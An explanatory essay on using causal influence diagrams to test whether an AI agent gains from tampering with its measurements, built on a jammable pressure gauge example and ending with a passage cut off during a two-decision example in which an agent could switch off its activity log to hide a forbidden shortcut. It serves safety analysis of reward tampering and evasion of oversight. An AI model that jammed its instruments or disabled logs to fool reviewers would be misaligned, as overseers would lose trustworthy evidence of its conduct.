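# Using causal influence diagrams to check whether an AI system gains from tampering with its measurements

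## Decisions, measurements and the diagrams that describe them

A causal influence diagram is a graph that describes a decision problem. Each node stands for a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects. Special node shapes mark what the agent chooses and what its objective rewards. Analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead took the objective and the environment as given and used the graph to predict how a machine learning system trained on that objective would behave. Researchers can use the same method to ask whether the system would gain by interfering with the instruments that people use to check it.

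Most safety checks rely on a stand-in for the fact that matters. An engineer reads a gauge to judge whether the pressure in a tank is safe, and a manager reads a log to learn what a software agent did overnight. The true state is the fact that matters, the reading is what the instrument shows, and the record is the stored log of readings or actions. An evaluator (a person, a program or another model) turns readings and records into a verdict or a reward. The check works only while the verdict follows the true state. If the system under check can influence the gauge, the log or the evaluator, it can earn a good verdict either by making the tank safe or by making the gauge show "safe", and an engineer who sees only the verdict cannot tell which happened.

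Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for agents that choose their actions to collect as much reward as possible. In one hypothetical case, a bug in a self-driving car's GPS receiver lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, also list agents that tamper with other targets, by rewriting the code of their own reward function or by influencing the users whose feedback trains a reward model.

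Some influence on a sensor is harmless. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, as its designers expected. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues therefore count an influence as tampering only when it pushes the relation between the observations and the task-relevant facts outside the range the designers intended. By the same reasoning, an influence on the instrument's condition, the record or the evaluator is tampering with a safety check if the verdict then no longer reflects the true state.

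### Where measurements enter a guaranteed-safe design

People still depend on instruments after proving a system safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, where a full proof is out of reach, a weaker guarantee such as a bound on the probability of a violation. They argue for this approach on the grounds that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers can miss a serious failure.

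The proof is about the model, so its logic holds whether or not any sensor works, but sensors matter for everything that connects the proof to the world. The specification can even refer to things nobody observes, which Dalrymple and colleagues count as an advantage.

Run-time monitoring is the clearest case. Since any world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators watch the deployed system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and disable the system if they find any. If nobody can safely switch the system off, as with the controller of a moving car, the researchers want a trustworthy backup to take over. But the monitor relies on sensors, and if the agent can influence them, the monitor may fail to detect that the model is wrong.

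Measurements also shape the world model. Engineers can write a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy or an ecosystem, where the model has to come from data. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a method that infers a probability distribution over candidate theories from the observations so far. The neural network that approximates this distribution can keep training at run time. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, while also building the symbolic abstraction used for verification. In such systems, a false reading does more lasting harm than a missed alarm because it enters the model on which every later proof depends.

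The third place is the training reward. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the way to maximise a reward based on human feedback may be to take control of the reward mechanism. Designers could avoid this by rewarding the true state directly, but often that isn't possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal influence diagram to make this point. A training objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe, so a variable hidden from them has no arrow into the agent's utility. In the paper's example, an AI weather reporter answers questions from a station's measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, so no one can grade its answers about sunshine against the truth.

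Later in the same example, the station's anemometer jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. If the developers check answers against a different station, a capable agent will ignore the jammed device and estimate the wind from its prior knowledge and the other measurements. If they score answers by agreement with the report, the highest-scoring answer is "no wind". Only the source of the reward differs between the two cases.

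Dalrymple and colleagues mention two defences relevant to measurement tampering. One is hardware, such as sensors built to reveal any tampering. The other is a conservative specification, such as a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence some part of the world. A verifier could try to establish from a causal graph that the AI meets this requirement. Such a specification needs a model that defines exactly what it means for the AI to gain by influencing something.

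### Causal graphs, functions and interventions

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces causal graphs with a garden. The graph has two variables, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the grass is healthy, and one arrow, from sprinkler to grass. The sprinkler is on half the time. If a visitor sees healthy grass, the probability that the sprinkler is on, written P(on | healthy), rises to 0.9. If a gardener transplants healthy grass into the plot, the probability, now written P(on | do(healthy)), stays at 0.5, because grass has no effect on sprinklers. The notation do(X = x) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and denotes an intervention, an outside action that sets X to the value x.

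Pearl's structural causal models let us calculate the answers to such questions. Each variable V has a structural function f_V that computes its value from its parents, the variables with an arrow into V, and a noise term ε_V, which stands for every influence the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else. An intervention do(X = x) replaces f_X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

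The graph must be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A directed path is a route along arrows that all point forward, such as X → Y → Z. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that information can pass both ways across an arrow, but influence passes only forward. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground doesn't cause rain. X can therefore influence Z only if a directed path leads from X to Z. Even with such a path, X may not influence Z, because a function's output need not depend on every input.

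A causal influence diagram sorts the nodes of such a graph into three types:

- A decision node, drawn as a square, is a variable that the agent chooses.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, holds a real number that the agent's objective adds up. No arrows leave it.
- An ordinary node, drawn as a circle and often called a chance or structure node, is any other variable.

Arrows into a decision node are information links, usually dotted, that show what the agent knows when it chooses.

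The diagram shows only the structure. A structural causal influence model adds a function for every variable except the decisions, and a probability distribution for the noise terms. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it in 2002. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces a related line of work to Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, who first combined Pearl's account of causation with game theory.

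The model lacks a rule for the decision, which the agent supplies. This rule is called a policy, written π, and it is a function from the agent's observations to a decision. It may also use a private noise term, so that the agent can choose at random. Adding π completes the model and makes it possible to compute the expected utility E_π[U], the average utility over all values of the noise. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected utility. This definition does not cover how a system might come to follow such a policy.

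### A tank with a gauge that can be jammed

An operator agent looks after a pressure tank and makes one decision, D: wait, vent the tank, or jam the pressure gauge. The full model has five variables.

| Variable | Node type | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, the decision | decision | wait, vent or jam, as the policy dictates |
| S, the true state of the tank | ordinary | 1 (safe) after venting; otherwise ε_S, a fair coin that gives 1 or 0 |
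| C, the condition of the gauge | ordinary | jammed if D = jam; otherwise honest |
| M, the reading | ordinary | equal to S if C is honest; 1 ("safe") if C is jammed |
| U, the utility | utility | M minus the cost of D: 0 for wait, 0.4 for vent, 0.1 for jam |

"Honest" means that the gauge's reading follows the tank. The coin ε_S is the only noise that matters, and the other variables follow exactly from their parents. The arrows are D → S, D → C, S → M, C → M, M → U and D → U. No arrow enters D, so the operator chooses without first looking at the gauge.

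Three directed paths lead from the decision to the utility. The path D → S → M → U, which the designer intended, runs through the tank. The path D → C → M → U runs through the gauge. The direct arrow D → U represents the utility lost by taking the action.

If the operator waits, the tank is safe half the time and the gauge reads accurately, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0.5. If it vents, the tank is certainly safe and the gauge reads "safe", which gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it jams the gauge, the gauge reads "safe" whether or not the tank is safe, which gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

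| Decision | Probability that the tank is safe | Probability that the gauge shows "safe" | Cost | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| vent | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| jam | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Jamming is optimal. Random choice does not help, since a policy that mixes the options gets a weighted average of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which cannot exceed 0.9. Venting and jamming both guarantee a "safe" reading, so they differ only in cost, and jamming stays optimal as long as it costs less than the 0.4 that venting costs. For larger models, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* describes PyCID, a Python library that computes optimal policies.

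If the designer could have based the reward on the tank's true state, with U equal to S minus the cost, the options would have ranked as intended, with 0.6 for venting, 0.5 for waiting and 0.4 for jamming. The choice between S and M also matters for a safety specification. The requirement "safe with probability at least 0.9" admits only venting if it is written about S, but admits both venting and jamming if it is written about M.

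The tank also shows how observing a measurement differs from setting it. While the operator waits, a "safe" reading proves that the tank is safe. If a technician forced the display to "safe", the tank would still be safe only half the time: P(S = 1 | do(M = 1)) = 0.5. Jamming also fixes M at 1, so an engineer who then reads "safe" learns nothing about the pressure.

A table of probabilities like the one above can't always tell us what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose the operator waited and the tank turned out safe. Would it also have been safe if the operator had jammed the gauge? In this model it would, because the same coin ε_S determines the state in both cases. A model with one coin for waiting and a separate one for jamming would give the same table, but the probability that the tank would also have been safe would be only 0.5. Answering such questions requires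 the structural functions, with the noise held fixed, and the formal definition of an incentive to control a variable is based on a question of this kind.

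## What it means to have an incentive to control a variable

Jamming the gauge gives the tank's operator a utility of 0.9, more than any other choice, but that number doesn't show which effect of jamming produces the gain. Jamming changes the gauge reading, subtracts 0.1 from the operator's utility and leaves the pressure random. To find the source of the gain, an analyst can work out how the utility would change if the gauge alone behaved as though the operator had chosen a different action. If the utility would change, the operator has a control incentive on the gauge.

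### The definition

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, state the definition with its conditions written out. A model with one decision D has a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π, there is a decision context o with positive probability and an alternative decision d for which

E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o].

A decision context is one combination of values of the variables that the agent observes before it chooses. The right-hand side is the policy's average utility in that context. The left-hand side is the average utility in the same context if X took the value it would have under d while the agent still followed π. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, calls this an instrumental control incentive, though its wording fixes the context first and leaves the choice of d implicit. The difference doesn't matter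 for the tank because no arrow enters D, so the only context is an empty one and o drops out of the formula.

The symbol U_{X_d} stands for a nested counterfactual, which is one hypothetical placed inside another. For the gauge C, with "jam" as the optimal policy and "wait" as the alternative, the calculation goes like this:

1. Fix the noise. Say the coin ε_S lands on 0, so an unvented tank is unsafe.
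2. Set D to wait and compute C. The gauge is honest. Keep this value, written C_wait, and throw away the rest of the run.
3. Set D back to jam, so that the operator again pays 0.1 and leaves the tank unvented. Replace the gauge's function with the constant "honest" and compute the utility. The gauge reports the unsafe tank truthfully, so U = 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.
4. Repeat with the coin on 1, which gives U = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and average the two results. This gives 0.4.

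When the gauge is actually jammed, the operator gets 0.9 whichever way the coin lands. Since 0.4 differs from 0.9, there is a control incentive on the gauge.

No action available to the operator produces the situation in step 3, where it incurs the penalty for jamming but the gauge stays accurate. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) makes this easier to picture by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the chosen variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the first copy makes any difference to utility, there is an incentive on the variable. In the tank example, one lever sets the gauge and another sets everything else. Leaving the second lever at "jam" and moving the first to "wait" lowers the operator's utility by 0.5.

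Statisticians know this quantity from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which could change test results directly or by changing attendance. The natural indirect effect through attendance is the change in test results if the lecture stayed offline but attendance moved to the level it would have with the lecture online. Carey and colleagues note that their definition is equivalent to saying that, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect on utility through X in some context.

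We can split the operator's gain in the same way. Switching from jam to wait changes its expected utility by 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The indirect effect through the gauge is −0.5. The remaining +0.1, calculated with the gauge held jammed, is the utility that the operator would lose by jamming and keeps by waiting.

The separate effects of a decision don't always add up to its total effect. Switching from jam to vent changes expected utility by −0.3 in total. The effect through the gauge is again −0.5, and the effect of everything else with the gauge held jammed is −0.3, which add up to −0.8. The two totals differ because an accurate gauge hurts the operator only if the tank is unvented. An analyst therefore can't treat the size of an indirect effect as a share of the agent's total gain.

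### Three settings of the tank

Changing the costs chosen for the tank example, or the reliability of venting, can change which variables the system has an incentive to control, even though the arrows in the graph stay the same.

In setting 1, the costs are the original ones. In setting 2, the designer has fitted a sturdier gauge, and jamming it costs 0.5. In setting 3, jamming also costs 0.5, while venting is cheaper at 0.2 but leaves the tank safe only with probability 0.9. (For setting 3, let ε_S take ten equally likely values. An unvented tank is safe for five of them, and a vented tank is safe for those five and four more.)

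| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of venting | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability that a vented tank is safe | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cost of jamming | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of wait / vent / jam | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.5 |
| Optimal decision | jam | vent | vent |
| Utility with gauge C as under another decision | 0.4: incentive | 0.6: none | 0.8: incentive |
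| Utility with true state S as under another decision | 0.9: none | 0.1: incentive | 0.3: incentive |
| Utility with reading M as under "wait" | 0.4: incentive | 0.1: incentive | 0.3: incentive |

In Setting 1, the operator jams the gauge. It has an incentive to control both the gauge and the reading, M. If M took the value it has under "wait", it would follow the coin, and utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. The operator has no incentive to control the true state. Because the jammed gauge already shows "safe", utility would still be 0.9 if the tank were as safe as venting would make it. This should worry the designer, because the operator gains nothing from a safe tank.

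**Setting 2.** Venting is now optimal and earns 0.6. If the operator vented but the gauge were in the condition that jamming would have produced, the gauge would still show "safe" and utility would stay at 0.6. The operator therefore no longer has an incentive to control the gauge, but now has one to control the tank's true state, as the designer wanted. If the operator vented but the coin still decided the tank's true state, average utility would be only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, because the 0.4 penalty for venting would still apply.

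In **Setting 3**, the operator vents again and leaves the gauge alone, for an expected utility of 0.7. Venting fails one time in ten, and the operator loses a full point when an accurate gauge shows that the tank is unsafe. If the gauge were jammed while the operator vented, it would always show "safe", and utility would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since 0.8 differs from 0.7, the operator has a control incentive on the gauge, even though its optimal policy never tampers with it.

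This follows from the "≠" in the definition. The calculation subtracts 0.2 for venting, the action the operator takes, but it doesn't subtract the 0.5 penalty for jamming because it sets the gauge to jammed directly. An agent can therefore have a control incentive even when tampering isn't optimal. In setting 3, the operator would benefit from a jammed gauge, but the penalty for jamming it outweighs the benefit. Suppose a software update added a combined option, "vent and jam", with a total penalty of 0.25. That option would earn 0.75, and the operator would start jamming the gauge.

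The sign of the difference helps interpret an incentive. In setting 1, the operator would lose 0.5 by undoing the jam, so its policy depends on the jam. In setting 3, it would gain 0.1 by adding a jam. Carey and colleagues cover both cases when they informally describe an agent as either benefiting from controlling X or losing utility if it loses that control.

In a third case, suppose that jamming froze the display at "unsafe", with the costs of setting 1. Without jamming, the operator would vent and earn 0.6, but jamming would cut this to 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The definition again gives an incentive on the gauge, though the operator now gains by keeping it working. An engineer who finds a control incentive on an instrument must still check the numbers to learn whether the agent would break the instrument, protect it or leave it alone. The path test can't distinguish these cases because it uses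 only the graph's arrows, which are the same in all of them.

### The conditions on policies and contexts

The words "for every optimal policy" matter when more than one policy is optimal. Suppose venting always works, and venting and jamming each reduce utility by 0.4. Both policies then give a utility of 0.6, so both are optimal. Under the policy that jams, restoring the gauge would lower utility to 0.1. Under the policy that vents, the gauge's condition makes no difference. Because one optimal policy doesn't depend on the gauge, there is no control incentive under the definition. But an agent that broke ties by tossing a coin would jam the gauge half the time. So when there is no control incentive, an agent can do as well as possible without relying on its influence over the variable, but some optimal agents may still influence it.

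The decision context matters once the agent can observe something. Suppose the costs are those of setting 1, and an ordinary variable F, the inflow to the tank, replaces the coin. F is low or high with equal probability, an unvented tank is safe exactly when F is low, and the operator sees F before it acts. When the inflow is low, the operator waits and earns 1, and jamming the gauge would add nothing. When it is high, waiting earns 0, venting 0.6 and jamming 0.9, so the operator jams. Restoring the gauge would leave it with −0.1. As Carey and colleagues word the definition, one such context is enough, so the model has a control incentive on the gauge even though the operator leaves it alone half the time. An audit that covered only days of low inflow would miss this incentive.

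Side effects alone don't create a control incentive. Suppose that venting also wets the floor. In setting 2, every optimal policy wets it, but there is no control incentive on the floor because its condition never changes the operator's utility. Researchers describe such changes with a separate concept, the impact incentive, and they also define intention separately.

### Value of control and the wizard

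Decision analysts had already studied a related question before influence diagrams were applied to AI systems. In 1966, Ronald Howard introduced the value of information, which measures what it is worth to learn a variable before deciding. Ross Shachter and James Matheson later developed the value of control, which measures what it is worth to set a variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes the value of control as the most that a decision maker should pay a wizard who can control the variable perfectly, an image borrowed from Shachter and David Heckerman. Shachter and Heckerman recall in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010) that causality was long taboo among decision analysts, even though many of its concepts are foundational to their field.

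Formally, X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where g is a new function for X that replaces f_X and may use only X's parents and its noise term. The agent picks its policy and the new function together.

In the tank, the wizard could jam the gauge with no penalty. The operator would then wait and get a payoff of 1. The value of controlling the gauge is therefore 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in setting 1, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in setting 2 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 in setting 3. Making the tank safe, or writing "safe" on the display, would have the same value in each setting. So value of control can't distinguish an operator that gains from a false reading from one that gains from a safe tank. It is also highest in setting 2, where there is no control incentive on the gauge.

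The two notions differ in two ways. First, the wizard can do things the agent can't, or can do them without giving anything up. Second, the agent can change its policy after the wizard acts, whereas the control incentive holds the policy fixed. The operator in setting 2 can reach the gauge, and it would gain from the wizard jamming the gauge only because it could then stop venting.

Real control is rarely perfect. In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, David and James Matheson (2005) grade interventions by a quality between 0 and 1, and warn that perfect control can be worth a great deal when slightly imperfect control is worth little. The tank example shows a mild version of this. Suppose that in setting 2 the wizard's free jam works only with probability q. Waiting then earns 0.5 + 0.5q, which beats venting's 0.6 only if q exceeds 0.2, so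 a wizard who succeeds less often than that is worth nothing to the operator.

An agent may also value control over an instrument for an innocent reason. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends a calorie intake from a fitness tracker's step count. The system would gain nothing from a false count or from fixing the count at some number. New firmware that made the count more accurate would help it give better advice, so the count has positive value of control. The tank's operator never looks at the gauge, so a more accurate gauge would not help it in this way.

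Value of information also measures how useful it is to detect tampering. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* works through a fire-alarm problem in which someone may have tampered with the alarm. If the decision maker learns whether the alarm was tampered with before deciding whether to check for smoke, expected utility rises by 1.7, so a tampering sensor can raise it by at most that much.

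### Why the intervention incentive was not enough

In the first graphical work on AI incentives, Everitt and colleagues (2019) adopted the concept of value of control almost unchanged. They said that an agent has an intervention incentive on X if choosing a new function for X along with its policy would raise its best attainable utility, which is the condition for positive value of control.

The term "intervention incentive" was chosen over "control incentive" because a control incentive should predict an agent's behaviour and, on this view, an agent can have one only for variables downstream of its decision. "Intervention" suggests a change from outside the model, so the term can sensibly apply to a variable that the agent cannot reach. Finding an intervention incentive on such a variable was still expected to be useful, because a model is only an approximation. If an agent would gain from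 controlling something that the model puts out of its reach, engineers should check that it really is out of reach.

A year later, Carey and colleagues argued that the notion overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. They gave the example of a chess program, which always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation because it would then win. But the program may have no way to make the opponent resign, so the incentive doesn't help predict which move it will play. They made the same criticism of observation incentives, the 2019 paper's counterpart for information. A pilot has an observation incentive on the aircraft's altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

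The control incentive fixes this problem by using X_d. If no decision can affect X, then X_d equals X for every d, so the nested counterfactual changes nothing and there is no incentive. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and colleagues kept both ideas. They went back to calling the wizard's question "value of control", its older name, and presented the control incentive as a refinement that covers only variables the agent can influence.

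Value of control, the older notion, remains useful when the tank's diagram might be wrong. If an engineer believes that the gauge is sealed and removes the arrow from D to C, there is no control incentive on the gauge, but its value of control is still positive, so the operator would gain if the seal failed.

### Response incentives

We can also look in the opposite direction, at the arrows into a decision, and ask which variables an optimal agent's decision depends on. A policy responds to X if, for some value x and some setting of the noise, the intervention do(X = x) changes the policy's decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy stays fixed while X changes, so an agent can respond only in ways its policy already specifies.

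In the version of the tank where the operator sees the inflow F, the inflow has a response incentive because the optimal policy waits when it is low and jams when it is high. It has no control incentive, because nothing the operator does affects it. The gauge has a control incentive but no response incentive. Observing a variable doesn't always produce a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He responds to the weather forecast, and through it to the weather, but has no reason to respond to whether his newspaper has arrived.

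Designers often want a response incentive. As *Agent Incentives* points out, an AI system with a response incentive on its shutdown button will shut down when someone presses the button. An engineer would likewise want the tank's operator to respond to a pressure alarm but not to control it.

In a diagram with a single decision, no variable can have both a response incentive and a control incentive. A response incentive requires a directed path from the variable to the decision, and a control incentive requires one from the decision to the variable. Together the two paths would form a loop, which causal influence diagrams don't allow. A physical alarm can still be subject to both incentives, because its state before the decision and its state afterwards are separate nodes. The agent can respond to the earlier signal and have an incentive to silence the later one.

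## The path test: how it works and what it leaves undecided

For an agent to have a control incentive on a variable, its decision must be able to affect the variable, and the variable must be able to affect its utility. Each condition corresponds to a path in the graph. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proved that an analyst who doesn't know the functions or probabilities can do no better than look for these paths. Their theorem covers diagrams with a single decision D:

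A graph admits a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node.

A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has the incentive in some decision context. The path test consists of checking the graph for a path that shows it admits the incentive.

### Running the test

A path through X has two parts, one from D to X and one from X to a utility node. The parts can't meet anywhere except at X, because that would create a loop. An analyst can therefore search for them separately:

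1. Start at D, follow the arrows forward and mark every variable along the way. These are the descendants of D.
2. Start at each utility node, follow the arrows backward and mark every variable along the way. These are the ancestors of the utility.
3. List the variables that carry both marks. The graph admits a control incentive on each of them.

Neither search follows any arrow more than once, so the test is fast even on very large graphs.

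In the tank diagram, the forward search from D finds the tank's true state S, the gauge's condition C, the reading M and the utility U. The backward search from U finds M, S, C and D. The graph therefore admits a control incentive on S, C and M. (It also admits one on U, but only in the trivial sense that the operator's decision affects its own utility.)

In the earlier variations on the tank, the inflow F gets only the backward mark, and the wet floor gets only the forward one.

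The test is also available as software. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it on an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The program needs only a list of arrows and the names of the decision and utility nodes. It returns the user's influenced opinions, the clicks and the posts themselves. It leaves out the user's original opinions and the algorithm's model of them because they come before the choice of posts, although both can have positive value of control.

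Carey's thesis extends the theorem to sets of variables. A graph admits a control incentive on a set if a suitable path passes through at least one variable in it, so an engineer can test a gauge, its record and its evaluator together.

### Why a missing path rules the incentive out

The proof uses a general result about causal models. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, showed that if no directed path leads from X to Y, then setting X to any value leaves Y unchanged, whatever the noise. This holds because we can write Y as a function of its parents, then replace each parent with its own function, and keep going. Each replacement brings in only parents of the variable it removes, so every variable that appears in the formula has a directed path to Y. X has no such path, so it never appears.

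For the tank, the formula starts as U = M − cost(D). Substituting for M introduces S and C, and substituting for those leaves only D and the coin ε_S. The wet floor never appears in the formula, so drying it can't change the utility.

Now suppose that no directed path leads from D through X to a utility node. There are two ways this can happen.

- No path leads from D to X. Then X has the same value under every decision, so X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every setting ε of the noise. The nested counterfactual sets X to the value it already had. Galles and Pearl prove that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else in the model, so the utility stays the same.
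- No path leads from X to any utility node. Then the utility is the same whatever value X takes, including the value X_d(ε).

In both cases U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε) for every value of the noise ε, so the averages of the two utilities agree in every decision context. A control incentive by definition requires those averages to differ, so there is no incentive.

The argument does not assume that the policy is optimal. If there is no path, the decision has no effect on utility through X under any policy, including a random one or that of a half-trained agent.

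The test also doesn't need the noise terms to be independent. The equality holds separately for each ε, so it doesn't matter how probable each ε is or which noise values tend to occur together. For example, hot weather might raise the pressure in the tank and also distort the gauge. If an engineer leaves the weather out of the diagram, the noise terms for S and C will be correlated, but a missing path still rules out the incentive.

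Other graphical tests don't have this advantage. The tests for value of information and for response incentives use d-separation, a rule for telling from a graph which variables can carry information about which others. Galles and Pearl point out that a causal graph also describes these statistical relationships when the noise terms are independent.

Suppose the tank's operator can see an outdoor thermometer before it acts, and the thermometer's only arrow points to D. In the graph, the thermometer is connected to the utility only through the decision, so by the d-separation test, seeing it has no value. But suppose heat, which the graph omits, drives both the thermometer and the coin, so that an unvented tank is unsafe exactly when the thermometer shows "hot". With the costs of setting 1, the operator can now wait on cold days and earn 1, and jam the gauge on hot days and earn 0.9. Its average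 utility rises from 0.9 to 0.95, so the thermometer is worth 0.05 and the d-separation test was wrong. The path test is still right that the operator has no control incentive on the thermometer, because the operator can't affect it.

Many causal diagrams, including those in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), show a shared hidden cause as a dashed arrow with two heads. The path test can ignore these arrows, because the agent can't influence anything through a hidden cause it can't affect. If the agent can affect the hidden cause, the diagram needs an ordinary arrow from D to each variable the agent can influence through it.

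### Why a path proves much less

Everitt and colleagues prove the other half of the theorem by showing how to build a model that has the incentive from any graph with a suitable path. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are fixed at 0.

For the gauge, the path is D → C → M → U. In the constructed model, C equals D, M equals C and U equals M, while the tank's state S is always 0. The graph still contains the arrows D → S, S → M and D → U, but the functions don't depend on them, which the definition of a model allows. The utility equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If C instead took its value under D = 0, M and U would also be 0. Because this changes the utility from 1 to 0, the model has a control incentive on the gauge.

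The copying model shows that the path test can't be improved using the graph alone, even though it isn't a realistic model of a pressure tank. Any test that used the same arrows to rule out a gain from tampering with the gauge would give the wrong answer for the copying model. To learn more, an analyst needs the functions and probabilities.

If there is no path, no model with that graph has the incentive. If there is a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but the engineer's model may not. For example, the test marks the gauge in both setting 2 and setting 3 of the tank, but the operator has a control incentive on it only in setting 3.

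The absence of the incentive in setting 2 also depends on venting working every time. If it worked 99 times in 100, the operator would still vent and would earn 0.99 − 0.4 = 0.59. With the gauge jammed, venting would earn 0.6. The two payoffs would no longer be equal, so there would be a control incentive on the gauge.

Galles and Pearl draw a similar distinction for causal effects. They call the lack of an effect stable if it holds in every model whose functions have the same inputs, and unstable if changing a function could create the effect. By analogy, the absence of an incentive is stable when the path test rules the incentive out, but unstable in setting 2.

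A path also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In setting 3, the operator would lose 0.4 if the tank's state were left to the coin and would gain 0.1 if the gauge were jammed. The test marks both variables in the same way, so it doesn't show which one matters more to the operator or whether either effect is large enough to worry about.

The same asymmetry applies to the arrows. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* explains, an arrow means that one variable may affect another, so the assumptions in a diagram lie in the missing arrows. An engineer can draw D → C for a sealed gauge without assuming anything, but leaving it out assumes that the operator can never affect the gauge, which the engineer must justify separately.

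Adding an arrow can create a path but can never remove one, so an engineer who isn't sure whether an arrow belongs should draw it. If the test still finds no path, it would have found none without the arrow either. But drawing every conceivable arrow makes the test useless, because the diagram then has a path through almost every variable.

The path test also applies to intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose through the agent's influence on a variable. Both require a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. Without such a path, an agent can still change the variable as a side effect, but not intentionally.

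Carey adds that intention depends on what the agent believes. If the tank's operator wrongly believes it can jam a sealed gauge, it may intend to do so, even though an accurate diagram has no arrow from D to C. To rule out such attempts, an analyst would have to run the test on a diagram of the operator's beliefs.

### Agents that make several decisions

The theorem covers one decision, but most agents act many times, and whether they gain by influencing a variable now may depend on what they do later. Carey solves this by examining one decision at a time and fixing a rule for each of the others. The fixed rules turn those decisions into ordinary variables with known functions. This leaves a single-decision model, so the original definition applies.

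The answer can change with the rules that the analyst fixes. Carey therefore defines four versions of a control incentive at a given decision.

| Version | When the decision has the incentive |
| --- | --- |
| Every policy | Whatever policy supplies the rules for the other decisions |
| Every optimal policy | Whichever optimal policy supplies them |
| Some optimal policy | For the rules of at least one optimal policy |
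| Some policy | For the rules of at least one policy, good or bad |

Each version implies the one below it. The versions limited to optimal policies apply to an agent that has finished learning, while the other two also cover an agent that still makes poor choices elsewhere.

The path test can rule out all four versions at once. The analyst redraws every other decision as an ordinary node and runs the test on the remaining decision. If there is no path, no choice of functions for the other nodes can produce the incentive. A rule for a redrawn decision is one of these functions, so no policy for those decisions can produce the incentive either. This rules out the weakest version, "some policy", and therefore the other three.

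When Fox and colleagues published PyCID in 2021, it could find incentives only in diagrams with one decision, and they listed support for several decisions as future work. An analyst can still use it for Carey's method by labeling only one node as a decision, because the program treats every unlabeled node as an ordinary variable.

Another approach is to merge all the decisions into one. Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision node can represent the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. But the merged diagram can't show at which step the incentive arises.

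### An agent that can switch off its log

Suppose a software agent makes two decisions. In D1, it leaves its activity log on or switches it off. In D2, it takes a forbidden shortcut or does the task properly. Reviewers who find the shortcut in the log reject the work. The agent's utility is 1 if it takes the shortcut with the log off, 0 if it takes the shortcut with the log on, and 0.5 if it does the task properly.

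The variable L is the state of the log, which copies D1. The arrows are D1 → L, L → U and D2 → U. The agent makes each decision without observing anything.

To test D1, we redraw D2 as an ordinary node. The path D1 → L → U remains, so the graph admits a control incentive on the log at D1. D2 has no such incentive under any policy, because no path leads from D2 to L. An engineer who tested only D2, the decision to take the shortcut, would therefore miss the possible incentive at D1.

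Whether the incentive at D1 actually exists depends on the rule for D2.

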